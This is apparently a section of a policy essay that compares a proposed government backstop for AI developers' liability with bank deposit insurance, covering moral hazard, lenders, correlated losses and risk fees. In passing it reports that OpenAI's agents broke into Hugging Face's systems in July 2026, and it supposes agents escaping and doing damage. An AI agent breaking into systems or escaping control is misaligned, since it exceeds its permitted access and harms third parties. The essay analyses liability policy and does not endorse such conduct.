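The best evidence that guarantees encourage risk-taking comes from banks, but a bank failure and an AI catastrophe hurt different people in different ways. A few of these differences make a backstop for AI developers less dangerous than deposit insurance, but most make it more dangerous.

### Victims who never chose the developer

Depositors can choose their bank and leave it, and deposit insurance removes their reason to choose carefully. Most victims of an AI accident would never have had that choice. Lawyers call them involuntary creditors, because the company owes them money for injuring them and they never agreed to deal with it. Hugging Face became one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. CSIS notes that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and so had little leverage afterward. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what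 the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper in September.

If a public fund had promised in June to pay Hugging Face for any break-in, OpenAI would have felt no less pressure to be careful, because Hugging Face had not been exerting any. Compensation might make some victims lax about their own defenses. For example, a hospital that expects full payment for a shutdown might keep fewer offline backups. That effect is probably small, since money doesn't undo a month of canceled surgery. A backstop that compensates strangers is therefore less dangerous than deposit insurance.

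Lenders, business customers and insurers did choose to deal with the developer. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt divide the restraint such parties impose on a firm into monitoring (studying its risks) and influence (charging more or leaving). Both depend on having money at risk and good information.

Bank bondholders demand little extra interest for risk when they expect the government to protect them. No law insures them, but in 1984 the government rescued Continental Illinois, one of the largest American banks, and protected all its creditors. Mark Flannery and Sorin Sorescu studied the interest that banks paid from 1983 to 1991 on subordinated bonds, which are repaid after deposits if a bank fails. In the early years, investors charged risky banks about the same as safe ones. By the end, after regulators had begun to let bondholders lose money, risky banks paid more. Viral Acharya, Deniz Anginer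 and Joseph Warburton later found that between 1990 and 2012 bond investors charged riskier financial companies more, except the largest, which they expected the government to save.

An AI backstop would pay victims and not bondholders, so it would protect lenders only indirectly. How much it protected them would depend on the size of loss at which it started to pay. Suppose the developer in the worked example had borrowed $20 billion of its $50 billion. After a $500 billion accident with no backstop, lenders and victims would together claim $520 billion, and lenders would get back less than 10 cents on the dollar. If the yearly risk of such an accident were 2 percent, lenders would want about 1.8 percentage points of extra interest to cover the expected loss, and at 4 percent about 3.6 points. If a free backstop paid everything above $25 billion, the developer would have $25 billion left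 after the accident, enough to repay the lenders in full, so they would no longer care how risky the developer was.

| The developer has $50 billion, of which it borrowed $20 billion | Owners act as if they would lose ($ billion) | Chance of accident per year |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop, lenders see its care and price it | 48 | 2.1% |
| No backstop, lenders can't see its care | 30 | 3.3% |
| Free backstop above 25 | 25 | 4% |

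If the state paid only after the developer had nothing left, and then took over the victims' claims, lenders would lose as much as they do now and would watch the developer as closely. The bond studies are therefore stronger evidence against a backstop that pays before the developer runs out of money than against backstops in general.

Lenders may not be watching AI developers closely even without a backstop. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that the market can't evaluate the most advanced models at all, because developers restrict access to them and the public tests have become too easy. Lenders can't see much more than insurers can. In the table, a backstop removes less discipline when lenders can't see the risk, since the risk rises from 3.3 percent instead of 2.1.

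Business customers have plenty of reason to watch AI developers but little influence over them. Their contracts usually limit what they can recover to a year's fees. Yet CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because there are so few developers to buy from. Their influence could grow if more suppliers appeared. A backstop that paid these customers in full would remove their reason to use that influence, much as deposit insurance did with depositors. They would keep that reason if the backstop paid only strangers, or covered only part of customers' losses.

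### A promise that cannot stop the accident

At its best, deposit insurance prevents bank runs without ever paying out, because depositors who believe the promise have no reason to run. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt stress that depositors must believe it in advance, because even a small chance that the fund will run out makes it sensible to withdraw first. A liability backstop for AI developers, by contrast, does not help prevent the harm it covers, such as damage from a botnet.

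The benefits of an AI backstop must therefore come from elsewhere, most obviously from compensating victims. Compensation moves a loss onto taxpayers without removing it, but this can be worthwhile because losing a dollar does more damage to a hospital close to closing than to the Treasury. In the worked example, the free backstop above $25 billion doubles the yearly risk and adds $10 billion of expected harm, while saving the developer $0.7 billion on precautions. Without it, victims expect to lose about $9 billion a year that nobody repays. The backstop is worthwhile only if each unpaid dollar causes more than a dollar of further damage, for instance through bankruptcies and untreated patients. A backstop that started at $50 billion would compensate victims just as fully and leave the risk at 2 percent, so it would easily pass the same test, ignoring the cost of raising the taxes.

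A backstop might also keep insurers in the market, and here the comparison with banks partly works. Trout and colleagues fear a slowdown after a large disaster, in which insurers suddenly withdraw AI cover, companies stop adopting the technology, regulators react harshly and investors pull out. Insurers and investors leaving together would resemble depositors in a run, and a guarantee could keep some of them from leaving. It would do less to prevent harsh regulation or win back customers who had stopped trusting AI.

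The state could also make that promise after the accident. Congress passed the terrorism insurance law fourteen months after September 11, and it still brought cover back. A delay that long is expensive, but Congress could shorten it by drafting the law beforehand. Deposit insurance has to be in place before a bank run, because a run is over in days. Developers might expect help and take a little less care, though the effect would be smaller than with a signed guarantee.

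Congress created deposit insurance to stop bank runs, then spent decades adding conditions to limit its side effects. A backstop for AI developers would prevent accidents mainly through the conditions the state imposed in exchange for cover. Without those conditions, it would create the moral hazard of deposit insurance with few of its benefits.

### Losses without a ceiling

No matter how badly a bank lends, its failure can't cost the FDIC much more than the bank's insured deposits, and selling the bank's loans usually recovers most of that amount. Sanneh (2026), in *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues*, reports that the failure of Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank in August would cost the FDIC's insurance fund $5.5 million.

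Nothing in a developer's accounts limits the harm it can do. According to CSIS, claims over AI mistakes already range from the 812 Canadian dollars that an invented refund policy cost Air Canada to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. The largest possible claim is also growing. A developer could double the state's exposure in an afternoon by giving the same customers a more capable model, whereas a bank has to attract twice as many deposits to double the FDIC's exposure, which takes time and shows up in its reports.

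Suppose the worst accident in the example grows from $500 billion to $5 trillion as models improve. The developer with $50 billion counts only its own losses, so it still runs a 2 percent risk each year without a backstop and a 4 percent risk with the free backstop for losses above $25 billion. But the backstop now adds $100 billion a year in expected harm instead of $10 billion. The same moral hazard therefore does far more harm when losses have no upper limit.

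A law can cap a backstop, as the terrorism program does at $100 billion. If an AI backstop paid at most $100 billion above a $25 billion retention, a fair premium at a 4 percent risk would be $4 billion a year instead of $19 billion. The government would know its maximum liability, but the victims of the $500 billion accident would be left with $375 billion of uncompensated losses. The government would then face the same pressure to exceed its written limit as it did when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

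An AI backstop could be stricter than deposit insurance in one respect. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt point out that ordinary insurance excludes some losses so that customers guard against them, while deposit insurance pays regardless of why the bank failed, so they consider it closer to a guarantee than to insurance. An AI backstop could pay the victims of a developer that had broken its safety conditions, then recover the money from the developer's remaining assets ahead of its lenders. Victims would be no worse off, and lenders would have a strong reason to ask whether the developer was meeting the conditions.

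### Five developers and 4,205 banks

The FDIC could charge 4,205 banks in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* (2026). Its fund held $161.1 billion at the end of June (ABA Banking Journal, *Quarterly Banking Profile*, 2026), or 1.48 percent of insured deposits (Crane Data, 2026), which implies that about $10.9 trillion of deposits were insured. The fund could pay for roughly 29,000 failures the size of Tioga-Franklin's. If it ran out, the FDIC could borrow from the Treasury and bill the banks, which earned $90.1 billion in the second quarter.

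An AI fund would have perhaps five members. If each took the ideal amount of care in the worked example, its fair premium for cover above a $25 billion retention would be about $0.95 billion a year. Together the five would pay $4.75 billion a year and need 100 years to save for one $475 billion payout, or 55 years if the fund earned 2 percent a year after inflation. Both periods are far longer than OpenAI, founded in 2015, or Anthropic, founded in 2021, has existed.

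If five developers each run a 0.2 percent yearly risk, there is about a 63 percent chance of at least one accident during the 100 years needed to fill the fund. After ten years the fund would hold about $48 billion before interest, a tenth of what it might owe. Filling it within a decade would cost each developer $9.5 billion a year, ten times the fair price, and the extra charge would not reward care.

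Billing the survivors afterward wouldn't work either. Four developers would owe about $119 billion each, more than twice what each has in the example. The same $475 billion spread over 4,205 banks would come to about $113 million per bank. The taxpayer would therefore be the real insurer of AI for decades, whatever the law called the fund. A backstop would be more dangerous for the public than deposit insurance because AI developers would not bear the cost of their industry's accidents as banks do when their premiums rise.

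One advantage of having few members is that a lab has far more reason to monitor four rivals than a bank has to monitor 4,204.

Losses that arrive together are harder to insure than independent losses with the same yearly average. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent yearly chance of an AI failure that costs $500 million. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals claim each year, and the total averages $5 billion and almost never passes $12.5 billion. If all 1,000 use one model that fails once a century, the yearly average is still $5 billion, but there are 99 years without a claim and one with a $500 billion bill. An insurer could cover the independent failures from its premiums, but the $500 billion bill would probably bankrupt it.

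Three companies supply the models behind most business use, so AI is nearer the second case. CSIS compares the danger to the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of Windows computers at once in July 2024. Trout and colleagues think private markets could bear a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, and that anything much larger would fall mainly on governments. They also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier. That is sensible for an insurer, but it removes private cover for the losses that would occur together.

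Many banks can also fail at once. By September, rising interest rates had left banks with $486 billion of paper losses on their securities, about three times the FDIC's deposit insurance fund. Most banks can absorb such losses from their own capital or hold the bonds until they are repaid, whereas a hospital whose system has failed needs the money that week.

A poorly designed backstop could make the clustering worse. A hospital that expected full compensation would have less reason to pay for a second model from another supplier, and if thousands of businesses reasoned the same way, more of them would fail on the same day. The state could counter this by paying less to companies that kept no fallback.

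### Harm that nobody can repay

When deposit insurance encourages one more bank failure, the harm is mostly financial, and the FDIC can repay insured depositors in full. One more AI catastrophe could kill many people, and no payment to the survivors could make up for those deaths.

If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* notes that even governments are judgment-proof against existential risks. Trout and colleagues agree that no institution can insure against extinction, but think that covering accidents correlated with extinction risk might help to control that risk.

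The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when a company causes a limited harm that could have been an uninsurable one, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the company took. Suppose agents escape and do $100 million of damage, and the court finds a one in 1,000 chance that the same escape would have caused $500 billion. The court would add $500 million in punitive damages.

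Trout objected that such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, that suitable near misses might be hard to find, and that juries' estimates would vary wildly. Developers might also find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety work. Trout preferred to charge developers before anything goes wrong, through the survey-based fee on large training runs described in the discussion of premiums. The fee would rise with "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for improvements in efficiency.

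A lawsuit threatens a developer only if somebody survives to bring it, but a fee due before training starts costs the developer money in any case. Trout acknowledges that the fee amounts to a tax on the harm a company may do to others. For extinction, it could only be a tax, since nobody would ever collect on the cover. It would create no moral hazard, because developers would get nothing in return that could make them careless.

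Trout would spend the money on safety research through quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds money according to how many of them contribute. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five labs give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one lab gives $5 million alone, the government adds nothing. The rule favors research that many labs would find useful, but a lab could draw more government money by posing as several, so Trout also proposes policing fraud and collusion.

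The hardest objection concerns the size of the fee. American regulators value a saved life at roughly $13 million. By that measure, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost about $100 quadrillion, before counting future generations. A one in a million chance of extinction from a training run would justify a fee of about $100 billion, and a one in 100,000 chance about $1 trillion. No survey can distinguish those two probabilities for an event that has never happened, yet either fee would stop most developers from training the model. The government would probably set a much lower fee, based more on what the industry could afford than on the danger.

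A fee also leaves the decision to the developer, which can pay and go ahead. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity works better than a price when a small mistake in the amount of a harmful activity would cause great harm. The most dangerous training runs meet that condition. For ordinary runs, where the harm is serious but recoverable, a fee is more attractive because it lets developers with valuable projects continue.

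People may also treat a fee as permission. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when day-care centers in Haifa began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, and the habit continued after the fines ended. An AI company differs from a parent, and a fee in the billions is harder to ignore than one of a few dollars. But staff who now argue against a risky run on moral grounds might be less persuasive once the company had paid for the risk.

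Trout's strongest reply is that developers could reveal how risky they think their work is without revealing their secrets, and that this would cost less than inspecting every lab. Trout also suggests an expiry date for the scheme, so that Congress would have to review whether it was working. Both points support adding a fee to hard limits on the worst risks, but they don't show that a fee could replace those limits.

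### What carries over

| Lesson from deposit insurance | Does it carry over to AI? | What is different | Danger compared with deposit insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners take more risk when others bear the loss | Yes | Applies only to losses the developer could have paid itself | Similar |
| Lenders stop watching a firm they expect the state to protect | Yes | Depends on whether cover starts before the developer's money runs out | Similar |
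| People with insurance choose less carefully | With changes | True of business customers, but strangers never chose | Lower for strangers |
| Owners should have their own money at stake | With changes | The developer must lose it before the backstop pays | Depends on the retention |
| Premiums should rise with risk | With changes | Little loss data, and no insured sum to charge on unless the law sets a ceiling | Higher |
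| Supervisors should act early | With changes | Needs warning signs other than capital, and closing a lab may not end the danger | Higher |
| The promise prevents the event | No | It may stop insurers from fleeing afterward, but not the accident | Higher, because there is less benefit to set against the risk |
| Insured deposits limit the loss | No | Harm can exceed anything the developer owns | Higher |
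| Thousands of firms share the cost | No | Perhaps five developers, whose customers could all fail at once | Higher for taxpayers |
| Money makes victims whole | No | Some harm is permanent, and some would leave nobody to pay | Higher |
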